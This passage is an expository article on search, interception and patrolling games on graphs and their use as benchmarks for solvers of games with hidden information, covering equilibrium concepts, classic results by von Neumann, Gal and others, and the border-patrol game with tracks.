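# Search and interception games on graphs as a test for solvers of games with hidden information

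## Game trees, information sets and two kinds of equilibrium

Search games and interception games are two-player games on a graph, a set of places (nodes) joined by connections (edges). One player, the evader, hides on the graph or tries to cross it. The other, the defender, moves one or more units to find or stop the evader. Neither player sees much of what the other does. Since 2012, computer scientists have used one of these games to test programs that compute good play under hidden information. In that game, the evader leaves tracks that the defender's units may find.

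"Good play" has two standard meanings here. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps the same strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. A game that barely uses a graph is enough to show most of the game theory behind both ideas.

### Three corridors

An evader must take one of three corridors. The defender posts a single guard in one of them, and neither player sees the other's choice. If the choices match, the defender catches the evader and scores 1, while the evader scores −1. Otherwise both score 0. The game is zero-sum because the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome.

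Suppose the defender always guards the first corridor. An evader who knows this takes the second and gets through every time. Likewise, a defender who knows which corridor the evader always takes will guard it and intercept the evader. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the evader would switch if both chose the same corridor and the defender would switch if they chose different ones.

So both players have to randomize. Suppose the defender guards the three corridors with probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$. These sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3, and an evader who knows the probabilities takes that corridor. The defender therefore cannot guarantee a catch probability above 1/3, and it guarantees exactly 1/3 by guarding each corridor with equal probability. The same reasoning applies to the evader. At least one of its three probabilities is 1/3 or more, and a defender who knows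 them guards that corridor, so the evader cannot guarantee a catch probability below 1/3. It guarantees 1/3 by choosing each corridor with equal probability.

A fixed choice is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over pure strategies is a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In symbols, with $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff and $-i$ for the opponent, $(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if

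$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for both players and every alternative } \sigma_i.$$

In the only equilibrium of the corridor game, both players choose at random with equal odds. Against an evader who does this, the guard does equally well anywhere, so it gains nothing by randomizing. The guard still randomizes so that an evader can't do better by choosing differently.

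That the defender's guarantee and the evader's guarantee meet at the same number, 1/3, is no accident of the example. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The common number is the value of the game. Because of this theorem, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) singles out two-player zero-sum games as the main class that game theory can really claim to solve. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same value, and a player who takes a strategy from one loses nothing if the opponent plays a strategy from another. The defender therefore never has to guess which equilibrium the evader will play. An equilibrium is also easier to compute in a zero-sum game. Linear programming, which optimizes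 a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, while no polynomial-time method is known for two-player games in general.

### Trees and what a player can see

Crossing a graph takes many steps, and each side may learn something on the way. The standard model for this is the extensive-form game, a tree of moves. Each node stands for one history of play and belongs either to the player who moves there or to chance, which picks a branch according to fixed, known probabilities. Each branch is an action, and each leaf has a payoff for every player.

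A game tree represents hidden information with information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player must therefore act the same way at every node in a set. The same actions must also be available at each of these nodes, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available moves.

Information sets allow a game tree to represent simultaneous moves. In the corridor game, suppose the evader moves first, choosing among three branches at the root. The defender then has three nodes, one below each branch, all in a single information set. The defender moves later in the tree but doesn't know which branch the evader chose, so the tree could equally put the defender first. Current software still represents simultaneous moves this way. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains a learning program on small games with hidden information, expands simultaneous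 moves into turns and leaves the first player's action out of the second player's information set before it scores the result.

Grouping the same three nodes into different information sets changes the value of the game, even though the moves and payoffs stay the same. If a camera watches the first corridor and the defender sees its picture before posting the guard, there are two information sets, one containing only the node "evader in corridor 1" and the other containing the remaining two nodes. The evader avoids the camera and chooses between the other two corridors with equal probability, so the value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With a camera in every corridor, each node is its own information set and the defender always catches the evader.

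Solvers usually also assume perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets its own moves or observations. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) defines this as the condition that, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player's own actions on the way from the root are identical. Otherwise, a player who remembered its actions could tell the nodes apart. The condition also covers observations if each action is labelled with the information set where the player took it. Without perfect recall, solving a game can become intractable (Farina, 2024).

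### Plans and local odds

In a game tree, a pure strategy specifies one action for every information set the player might face. The defender with one camera has two information sets with three actions at each, so it has nine pure strategies. With 20 such information sets, it would have $3^{20}$ pure strategies, about 3.5 billion, and a mixed strategy would assign a probability to each.

A behaviour strategy needs far fewer numbers. It assigns separate probabilities to the actions at each information set, and the player makes a new random draw on reaching that set. The defender with 20 information sets needs 40 free numbers, two for each set.

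With perfect recall the smaller object loses nothing. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy then has a behaviour strategy that reaches each leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponent does, and the other way round. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives the conversion. Take the total weight of all plans that agree with the player's own moves up to and including some action, and divide it by the weight of the plans that agree up to just before that action. The result is the probability of the action at its information set. (Where the denominator is zero the player never arrives, and any odds will do.)

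A behaviour strategy may be unable to reproduce a mixed strategy if the player forgets its earlier moves. For example, a defender guards corridor 1 or 2 on Monday and again on Tuesday, and its mixed strategy is a fair coin toss between "corridor 1 both days" and "corridor 2 both days". If the defender remembers Monday, it can get the same result with a behaviour strategy by tossing the coin on Monday and repeating the choice on Tuesday. If it forgets, both Tuesday nodes fall into one information set, so Tuesday's odds are the same whatever happened on Monday. With a fair coin on Monday, the two days then disagree half the time, so no behaviour strategy matches the original plan. Kuhn's equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies holds if and only if the game has perfect recall, according to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025).

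### How far from equilibrium

Most algorithms in this field approach an equilibrium without quite reaching it. Exploitability is the usual measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It measures how much the players could gain if each in turn switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed.

Suppose the defender wrongly guards the corridors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the evader correctly chooses each with equal probability. A best-responding evader would avoid the first corridor and be caught only a quarter of the time. The defender's strategy therefore falls short of the game's value by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, while the evader's has no shortfall. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) adds the two shortfalls to get NashConv, here 1/12, and averages them to get exploitability, here 1/24.

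Computing this does not require knowing the value of the game. It is the sum of what each player would earn by best-responding to the other, which is 1/3 for the defender and −1/4 for the evader, again giving 1/12. The value cancels in the sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

Papers define exploitability differently, so a factor of two between their reported values may come only from the definition. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. If exploitability is the average of the two players' possible gains, a pair with exploitability ε is only guaranteed to be a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, as *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) points out, because all of the possible gain may belong to one player. The corridor example is such a case, with an average of 1/24 and an evader who could gain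 1/12. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) applies the word to a single strategy instead, which makes the defender's exploitability 1/12.

### Committing first

Patrols often work in plain view. An evader who watches the corridors for weeks learns how often the guard stands in each, but not where the guard will stand tomorrow, because the defender picks a new position at random each day. Game theorists model this by making the defender a leader, who commits to a mixed strategy, and the evader a follower, who observes that strategy and plays a best response. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the founding assumption of the scheduling systems used at Los Angeles airport and by the US air marshals.

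The follower observes the odds but not the draw. The evader would always get through if it saw the guard's actual post each morning, but it still has a 1/3 risk of being caught when it sees only the equal odds. In a tree game, the leader commits to a whole behaviour strategy before play starts. The follower knows this strategy, but during play it sees only what its information sets allow.

Outside zero-sum games, a player can benefit from committing to a strategy first. Conitzer illustrates this with the game below. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

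| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, U gives the row player more than D whatever the column player does. The column player anticipates this and plays L, so each gets 1. If the row player is instead a leader who commits to D, the column player, as follower, does best with R, and the leader gets 2. Committing to U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51 is better still, because R remains the follower's best response and the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

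Pushing the odds closer to even brings the leader closer to 2.5, but at exactly even odds the follower is indifferent between L and R. If it picks L the leader gets 0.5. Without a rule for ties there is no best commitment, only an endless series of slightly better ones. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium settles the matter in the leader's favour. Write $BR(x)$ for the set of the follower's best responses to the leader's strategy $x$. The pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if $y^*$ belongs to $BR(x^*)$ and

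$$u_L(x^*, y^*) = \max_{x} \; \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

The second maximum is the tie-breaking rule. The follower never needs to randomize, because one of its tied pure strategies is at least as good for the leader as any mixture of them. Bošanský and Čermák build this into their definition for tree games in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*.

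The usual defence of breaking every tie in the leader's favour is that the leader can adjust its odds slightly, as with 0.49 and 0.51, so that the follower strictly prefers the response the leader wants, and lose almost nothing by doing so. This works in most games, but it leaves the follower close to indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the payoffs of a one-shot game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is either pure or relies on a tie that the follower could break to the leader's harm. A follower who makes small mistakes can therefore do real damage whenever the leader's best plan involves randomizing, as it nearly always does for a patrol.

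None of this arises in zero-sum games. There the follower's best response is by definition the worst outcome for the leader, and all tied responses give the leader the same payoff. The leader is maximizing its worst-case payoff, which is the left side of von Neumann's equation. So the defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, and the defender does equally well whether or not the evader has learned that strategy by watching.

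In other games it can make a difference. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that simultaneous moves may be the better model when the officers are undercover, because an attacker can hardly observe them. A practical advantage of the leader's model is that the evader needs to know only the probabilities with which the defender chooses its strategies, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it must also work out what the defender wants. The defender loses nothing by being able to commit, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy and, with ties broken in its favor, do at least as well as in the equilibrium.

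### Solving a game

Solving a zero-sum game exactly means finding a pair of strategies with zero exploitability, which also gives the value of the game. Linear programming does this for trees of moderate size, using a compact encoding of strategies called the sequence form. Solving a game approximately means bringing exploitability below some tolerance, and the tolerance means little unless the scale of the payoffs is known. An error of 0.01 is one extra escape in a hundred in the corridor game, but it is negligible in a game with payoffs in the thousands. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, has been considered essentially solved since 2015 because the remaining exploitability is so small that a person could not reliably distinguish it from zero in a lifetime of play.

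*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by a large margin. This result is superhuman, but it does not establish an upper limit on what a best-responding opponent could gain against the program. Finding the exact limit normally requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is feasible for small test games but infeasible for games like no-limit poker, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points.

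Approximate commitments are harder to judge than approximate equilibria. In a zero-sum game, computing a best response to each player's strategy bounds the value from both sides. The lopsided guard above guarantees the defender at least 1/4, and the random evader holds the defender to at most 1/3, so the value lies between the two. In a general-sum game, computing the follower's best response, with ties broken in the leader's favor, gives the leader's payoff from a particular commitment but not how much better another commitment could do.

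## Hide-and-seek, pursuit, patrol and interception: the family of games

The corridor game leaves out most of what makes searching a graph hard, such as distance, time and the chance to learn during the search. Researchers have added these features in many combinations, producing a large family of games with overlapping names. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, traces most of the family to the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. At first, analysts took the probability of the target being in each place as given and worked out how to spread the search effort. As submarines became more mobile, researchers began to treat the target as an opponent with choices of its own.

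These games differ mainly in whether the evader moves, what each side sees, whether the payoff depends on the time to capture or only on whether the evader is caught, and whether the evader is trying to reach a destination. Depending on the game, the evader is called a hider, princess, robber or attacker, and the defender a searcher, monster, cop or patroller.

| Game | Evader | What the players see | Payoff | Destination |
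|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's hide-and-seek | Stays put | Nothing | A fine if found | None |
| Search on a network | Stays put | Nothing | Time to capture | None |
| Princess and monster | Moves | Nothing until capture | Time to capture | None |
| Cops and robbers | Moves | Everything | Whether capture is certain | None |
| Network interdiction | Crosses | Nothing | Probability of detection | Yes |
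| Patrolling | Attacks one node | Nothing, or the evader watches the patrol | Probability of interception | A node of its choice |

### Hiding in a table of fines

In von Neumann's 1953 game, the evader hides in one cell of a square table and the defender searches one row or column. Each cell has a fine, which the evader pays if the defender searches the row or column containing it. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, describe the same game on a graph. The rows and columns are nodes, and each cell is the edge joining its row to its column. The evader hides on an edge, and the defender tries to guess one of its endpoints.

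Flood (1968), in *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann*, solves a small case with these fines:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

An evader who always hides in the cell with the lowest fine pays 1 every time to a defender who knows it. The evader does better by mixing two cells that share no row or column, because every row and column then contains exactly one of them. If it hides in the cell with fine 10 with probability 1/11 and in the cell with fine 1 with probability 10/11, it pays 10/11 on average whichever row or column the defender searches. Mixing the other such pair, whose fines are both 2, would cost it 1 on average. The defender can guarantee an average of at least 10/11 by searching row 2 and column 1 with probability 5/11 each and column 2 with probability 1/11, so the value of the game is 10/11.

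The same idea works for a table of any size. The evader picks $n$ cells, one in each row and column, and hides in each with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its fine. With $g_1, \dots, g_n$ for the fines, the expected payment is

$$\frac{1}{1/g_1 + 1/g_2 + \dots + 1/g_n},$$

so the evader wants the set of cells with the largest sum of reciprocals. Finding it is the assignment problem, which is usually described as matching $n$ workers to $n$ jobs so that the total value is as large as possible. A table with 20 rows has more than $10^{18}$ such sets, but standard methods find the best one in polynomial time. The linear program is also small. As Adler and colleagues explain, its constraints are the game's own payoff table after rescaling, with $2n$ rows for the defender and $n^2$ columns for the evader.

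Galichon and Jacquet (2024), in *The matching problem with linear transfers is equivalent to a hide-and-seek game*, drop the zero-sum assumption. They let the evader's loss differ from the defender's gain, and let both depend on whether the defender searched the row or the column. The equilibria still correspond one-to-one to solutions of a matching problem, but that problem is no longer a linear program.

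### Searching for an evader who stays put

In von Neumann's game, the defender can search any line immediately, without travelling to it. Rufus Isaacs added travel time in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. In his game, the evader picks a point in a region, the defender picks a route through the region, and the payoff is the time until discovery. According to *A Review of Minimum Cost* (2025), this game inspired Shmuel Gal to define search games on networks in 1979. In Gal's version, the defender starts at a known node and moves at speed 1 along arcs of given lengths. The evader hides anywhere on the network, including partway along an arc, and wants the search to last as long as possible.

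In one small example tree, a road of length 2 leads from the defender's start to dead end A. Another road, of length 1, leads to a fork, and from there a road of length 1 leads to dead end B and a road of length 2 to dead end C. The total length is 6. To visit everything and return, the defender must travel each road twice, so the tour has length 12. The defender can pick one such tour and toss a coin to decide its direction. If the tour reaches a dead end at time $t$, the reversed tour reaches it at time $12 - t$, so the average is 6 for every dead end. The average is no higher for points along the roads, so this strategy guarantees an expected time of at most 6 to reach any point.

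The evader can guarantee 6 as well. It hides only at dead ends, and at each fork it divides its probability in proportion to the length of road beyond. The two branches at the start have lengths 2 and 4, so A gets probability 1/3 and the other branch 2/3, which splits into 2/9 for B and 4/9 for C. A defender who visits A, B and C in that order reaches them at times 2, 6 and 9, and the expected time is

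$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 9 = 6.$$

Visiting C first, then B, then A gives times 3, 6 and 10, again averaging 6. Lidbetter (2022) explains why in *An Introduction to Search Games*. When a defender can search two parts of a network in either order, it should start with the part with more probability per unit of search time. The evader's distribution makes this ratio equal for all branches at a fork, so the defender gains nothing by choosing one order over another and only wastes time by leaving a branch half-searched.

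Gal proved that the value of every tree is its total length, whatever its shape. On a ring the value is only half the total length, because the defender can go all the way round without retracing its steps. The same holds for any Eulerian network, meaning one that a closed tour can cover using each arc exactly once. In general, write $\mu$ for the total length and $\bar\mu$ for the length of the shortest closed tour that covers the network, known as a Chinese postman tour. The value $V$ then satisfies

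$$\frac{\mu}{2} \le V \le \frac{\bar\mu}{2} \le \mu.$$

The coin toss gives the upper bound $\bar\mu/2$. For the lower bound, the evader hides uniformly at random. The defender covers at most length $t$ by time $t$, so it needs at least $\mu/2$ on average to find the evader.

The coin toss is not always optimal. Gal (2000), in *On the optimality of a simple strategy for searching graphs*, proved that it is optimal exactly when the network consists of Eulerian pieces joined together like a tree. The solution gets much harder just outside this class. For two nodes joined by three arcs of length 1, the shortest tour has length 4, so the coin toss guarantees an expected search time of at most 2. The value of the game is $(4 + \ln 2)/3$, about 1.56. To achieve it, the defender first crosses to the far node. With probability 3/4, it then searches the other two arcs in turn. Otherwise it goes part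 of the way back along a second arc, turns round at a point chosen at random from a continuous range, and then searches the rest. Lidbetter (2015), in *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour*, considers such a strategy impractical and proves that the coin toss never takes more than 4/3 of the optimal time on any network. A defender who accepts that loss needs only a shortest tour, which a computer can find in polynomial time.

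### An evader who moves in the dark

Isaacs also posed a harder problem, the princess and monster game. Both players move around a completely dark room. The monster has a known maximum speed, and the game ends when the two come within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The payoff is again the time this takes. The problem stayed open until the late 1970s, when Gal solved it for convex rooms in the limit of small $\varepsilon$. With $|\Omega|$ for the area of the room and a monster of speed 1, Hohzaki gives the result as

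$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} 2\varepsilon V(\varepsilon) = |\Omega|.$$

The monster sweeps a strip of width $2\varepsilon$, so it takes about $|\Omega|/2\varepsilon$ to cover the room once. It would find a motionless princess halfway through on average. By moving well, the princess doubles this average time. She runs to a random place, waits there for a while, and then runs to another random place chosen independently. If she moves too often, she is more likely to run into the monster, and if she waits too long, the monster's search is more likely to reach her. The monster divides the room into narrow rectangles and searches them one after another, picking each at random.

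Under these strategies, the princess may have moved into any area the monster has already searched, so the chance of capture per unit of time stays close to $2\varepsilon/|\Omega|$ and the average time to capture is about $|\Omega|/(2\varepsilon)$. The solution depends on the players seeing nothing and on the room being large compared with $\varepsilon$.

Without the second condition, the problem is hard even on a line. Suppose both players have speed 1 on an interval of length 2, and the monster starts at a random end and sweeps to the other. The princess can wait in the middle and run to one end just before the monster arrives. Half the time she runs into it at about time 1, and otherwise it catches her at the end at time 2, so the average capture time is about 1.5. The monster can do better than this sweep, but the work that Hohzaki surveys contains no exact value for the game, only a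 proof that it lies between 15/11 and 13/9.

### Certain capture

Graph theorists changed the goal to guaranteed capture. In 1976 Torrence Parsons asked how many searchers it takes to catch an evader on a given network, however it moves. The problem involves no probabilities, and a solution is a number of searchers with a schedule for them.

In cops and robbers, the goal is also guaranteed capture, but the players take turns and see everything. Each position is therefore its own information set, so neither side has any reason to randomize. A program can start from the positions where the cop has caught the robber and work backwards, marking each earlier position from which the cop can force a capture. With one cop and one robber on a graph of 100 nodes, there are only 20,000 positions to check, counting whose turn it is.

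The number of searchers needed depends heavily on whether they can see the evader. On a star with three long arms, one searcher who can see the evader catches it by going to the centre and then following it down its arm. A single searcher who cannot see the evader can never be certain of a capture, because the evader can move between the other two arms while the searcher is in the first. Two searchers are enough, with one standing at the centre while the other searches each arm in turn. For very fast evaders, the number of searchers needed is closely related to a standard measure of the graph's structure, which is treewidth if they can see the evader and pathwidth if they cannot.

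### Stopping an evader who has to cross

Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied drug smuggling by river, road and air in Latin America and the Caribbean. In their game, unlike the earlier ones, the evader has a destination and picks a path to it from a starting node. The defender sets up an inspection point on one arc. If the path uses that arc, the defender detects the evader with a known probability, which may differ from arc to arc.

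The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. A street grid ten blocks on each side has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners but only 220 street segments. The evader can work with arcs instead of paths, because however it randomizes over paths, its chance of being caught depends only on the probability $x_e$ that it crosses each arc $e$. These probabilities form a flow, in which whatever enters an intermediate node also leaves it. If the defender inspects arc $e$ and has detection probability $p_e$ there, it catches the evader with probability $p_e x_e$. The evader therefore chooses the flow that minimizes the largest of these products, which is a version of the maximum-flow problem and can be solved in polynomial time.

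The defender's side of the solution is a cut, a set of arcs that every path must cross. It inspects the arcs of a cut $C$ with probabilities proportional to $1/p_e$, and choosing the best cut gives

$$V = \max_C \frac{1}{\sum_{e \in C} 1/p_e}.$$

For three parallel corridors with perfect detection, the interception probability is 1/3, as in the corridor game. Now suppose all three corridors lead to a bridge where an inspector notices only half of those who cross. The bridge is a cut by itself, and guarding it raises the interception probability to 1/2, so the defender should move there despite the poorer detection.

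The calculation works because neither player learns anything during play. If the defender could react to signs of the evader's route, the probabilities on single arcs would no longer determine the outcome.

### Patrols and attacks that take time

*Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) models defenders that move, such as museum guards and airport police, whereas the defender in an interdiction game stays in one place. The evader, here an attacker, chooses a node and a starting time and needs $m$ uninterrupted periods there. The defender walks along the graph and wins if it visits that node during the attack. On a graph with $n$ nodes, the value lies between $1/n$ and $m/n$. The defender guarantees the lower bound by waiting at a random node. The attacker enforces the upper bound by attacking a random node at a fixed time, since a walk reaches at most $m$ nodes in $m$ periods.

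On a ring with at least $m$ nodes, a defender who starts at a random node and keeps walking in one direction reaches the upper bound, because the walk visits $m$ different nodes in any $m$ periods. For six nodes and attacks of three periods, the value is 1/2. Removing one edge turns the ring into a line and lowers the value to 3/8 when the game lasts five periods. Alpern and colleagues get such results by using symmetry, discarding strategies that are never better than others, and splitting the graph into parts. They doubt that closed formulas exist in general, and expect even computation to be difficult because the number of possible walks grows quickly. *Patrolling a Border* (Papadaki and colleagues, 2016) later solved the line for every length and attack duration. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) remarks that this solution is very complicated for such a simple graph.

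Artificial intelligence researchers use a nearly identical name, "patrolling security games", for games with different information. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015), the attacker knows the defender's strategy and also sees where the patrol is at every turn before deciding whether to strike. The steady walk round the ring is useless against this attacker, who can wait until the patrol has just left a node, strike there, and finish before it returns. The defender therefore has to keep making random choices as it walks.

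Basilico and colleagues add an alarm that reports an attack without giving its exact location. If the alarm is reliable, the defender's best plan is to wait in one place and respond to signals. Computing the best response takes polynomial time on lines and rings. It is NP-hard on trees, so no polynomial-time method is known for them, although trees were the easy case in Gal's game.

### Formulas and test instances

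Operations researchers wanted formulas for practical reasons. A formula covers a whole class of networks and shows which features matter. In Gal's game on a tree, for example, only the total length matters. The strategies behind a formula can also be simple enough for people to carry out, such as a fixed tour with a coin toss. Hohzaki describes researchers in the field as more interested in finding and modelling new problems than in general methods, and as borrowing methods from elsewhere when needed. The drawback is that small changes in the rules or the graph, such as a third arc between two nodes, can produce a game that existing theory cannot solve.

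Computer scientists came to similar games through their work on solution methods. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) had a robot plan a path while an opponent placed sensors to observe it. The robot has far too many possible plans to list in a table, but if the sensor positions are fixed, ordinary planning software quickly finds its best path. The paper's algorithms use such best responses, and on the path-planning problem they were at least ten times faster than solving the linear program directly. McMahan and colleagues used the robot's map as a test instance for measuring running time, rather than to prove a theorem about maps.

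In 2009, Halvorson, Conitzer and Parr extended this to a game in which the evader moves on a graph for several steps and the defender searches several sets of nodes at each step. They also built up their solution from best responses, but finding a best response in this game is NP-hard, so they used approximate best responses for the defender. The two traditions have since drawn closer. For example, *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2019) appeared in an operations research journal and cites both Gal and McMahan.

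In operations research, "search game" covers the whole family, and the best-known theorems concern an evader with no destination and a payoff measured in time. In work on game solvers, the term often means one game, in which the evader tries to cross a graph and leaves tracks that patrols may find. Operations researchers would more naturally call that an infiltration game, since the evader is heading for a goal and the payoff depends on whether it gets there. Gal's theorems therefore do not give the game's value, even on a tree. They also assume that players see nothing before the game ends, so a pure strategy is a route chosen in advance, whereas a patrol that may find tracks needs a plan for what to do after each possible discovery.

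## The standard test game: crossing a graph and leaving tracks

US border patrol agents often use fresh footprints or tyre tracks to intercept people who have already crossed. Earlier patrolling models left tracks out, because any detection of the evader ended the game. In 2012 Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues added tracks to such a game in *Iterative Algorithm for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Extensive-form Games with Imperfect Information*. They worked in Prague and in El Paso, on the Mexican border, with some funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The paper mainly presents a new solver, and uses the game, a simplified border patrol, to test it.

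### The rules

The evader starts at node E of a small graph and tries to reach node D. The defender has two units, each with its own zone between E and D. Each turn, the evader and both units simultaneously move to an adjacent node or stay where they are. The defender wins if one of its units is on the same node as the evader, and the evader wins if it reaches D. If neither happens within a fixed number of turns, the game is a draw.

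Neither player sees the other's pieces before the game ends, but the evader leaves tracks in the nodes it visits. A defender unit that later reaches one of these nodes finds the tracks. In some instances the evader also has a slow move, which takes two turns because it spends one removing its tracks from the node.

Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) give the fullest rules in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*. The winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and both players score 0 in a draw. The defender's units can start anywhere in their zones. The evader may not wait in the two leftmost nodes, so it can't get a draw by never leaving the start.

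With these payoffs, the defender's expected score is the probability of a capture minus the probability of a crossing, so the value of the game doesn't give the capture rate. A score of −1/3 could mean that the evader crosses in two plays out of three and the defender catches it in the other, or that the evader crosses in one play out of three and the other two are draws.

An instance is defined by its graph, its turn limit and whether slow moves are allowed. The 2014 experiments used three graphs, called G1, G2 and G3, with limits of three to seven turns. Even a few extra edges can change the game considerably, so two papers that report results for "the search game with six turns" may be about different games.

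### One play, turn by turn

Suppose three columns of nodes, A, B and C, lie between E and D. Each column has a top node (1), a middle node (2) and a bottom node (3). The evader can move from E to any node in column A. It then moves to the same row of column B, to the same or a neighbouring row of column C, and then to D. Unit 1 moves up and down column A, and unit 2 moves up and down column C. Column B is unguarded. The game lasts at most five turns, and the evader may not wait at E.

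| Turn | Evader | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | What the defender knows | What the evader knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E | A2 | C2 | The evader is at E | Only the two zones |
| 1 | A1 | A2 | C2 | The evader is in A1 or A3 | Unit 1 is not in A1 |
| 2 | B1 | A1, finds tracks | C2 | The evader is in B1 | Nothing new |
| 3 | C1 | A1 | C2 | The evader is in C1 or still in B1 | Unit 2 is not in C1 |
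| 4 | D | A1 | C2 | The evader has crossed | It has won |

After turn 1 the defender can rule out A2, because unit 1 is there and has not caught the evader. The tracks in A1 show that the evader has been there and left, so it must be in B1, the only node it could have moved to. If unit 1 had gone down to A3 instead and found no tracks, the defender would have known that the evader had taken the top row, but not whether it was in B1 or still in A1.

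One player controls both units, so unit 2 can act on what unit 1 finds. The evader can reach C1 or C2 from B1, and unit 2 can cover either one. Here unit 2 stays in C2, but the evader moves to C1.

The evader also has to guess, because it doesn't know whether the defender has located it. Suppose it takes the top and bottom rows equally often and, ignoring the option to wait, then goes straight on with probability 2/3 and to C2 with probability 1/3. If unit 1 stays in A2 and learns nothing, C1, C2 and C3 are equally likely, so unit 2 catches the evader with probability 1/3. If unit 1 finds the tracks, unit 2 goes to C1 and succeeds with probability 2/3. If the evader instead went straight on or to C2 with equal probability, it would be caught with probability 1/2 in both cases. Its best choice depends on how often it expects the defender to check for tracks.

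A slow move would have been a mistake in this play, because the evader would still have been in A1 removing its tracks when unit 1 arrived in turn 2 and caught it. If unit 1 had stayed in A2 that turn, the evader could have left A1 without tracks and reached D in turn 5. A unit that checked A1 in turn 3 would have found nothing, and the defender could not have told whether the evader had removed its tracks there or come through A3. With a limit of four turns, a slow move would have left the evader too little time to cross.

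### Versions with different payoffs and information

Later papers changed the payoffs, the number of destinations and what the players see. The table also includes two games without tracks that researchers use for similar tests.

| Version | Turns | Destinations | Evader's payoff | Defender's payoff | Information during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum original | 3–7 | 1 | 1 for crossing, −1 if caught, 0 at the turn limit | The opposite | The defender can find tracks |
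| General-sum, 2015 | 4–6 | 3 | 1 to 2, depending on the destination | 1 for a capture | The defender can find tracks |
| Quasi-perfect, 2018 | Varies | 2 | 5 or 10 for crossing, 0 if caught, −∞ at the turn limit | 1 for a capture, 0 at the turn limit | The defender can find tracks |
| Warsaw Search Games | 4–6 | Several | 1 to 2 for crossing, −1 if caught, 0 at the turn limit | Positive for a capture, −1 for a crossing, 0 at the turn limit | The defender can find tracks |
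| Graph Pursuit | 5 or 6 in the tests | 1 | 2 for crossing, −1 if caught, 0 at the turn limit | The opposite | Both players see nodes up to distance 2 |
| Warehouse Games | 3–8 | Several | Depends on the node, 0 at the turn limit | Depends on the node, 0 at the turn limit | None |

Bošanský and Čermák wanted to compute the best strategy for the defender to commit to. In a zero-sum game this is just an equilibrium strategy, so they used a general-sum game. They gave the evader three destinations and drew its reward for each at random from the interval [1, 2]. The defender gets 1 for a capture, wherever it happens. The evader therefore prefers some destinations to others, and a defender who commits first can take advantage of this.

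Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018) used a similar game in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, which studies commitments that remain sensible even after a player has made a mistake. They wanted the evader to try to reach a destination, so it receives minus infinity if time runs out. Any plan that might run out of time is therefore worse than certain capture, which gives the evader 0.

This changes what patrols can achieve. Suppose that a capture costs the evader 1, a draw pays 0, and a crossing pays $r$. If the evader can wait safely, trying to cross with success probability $p$ is worth the risk only if

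$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

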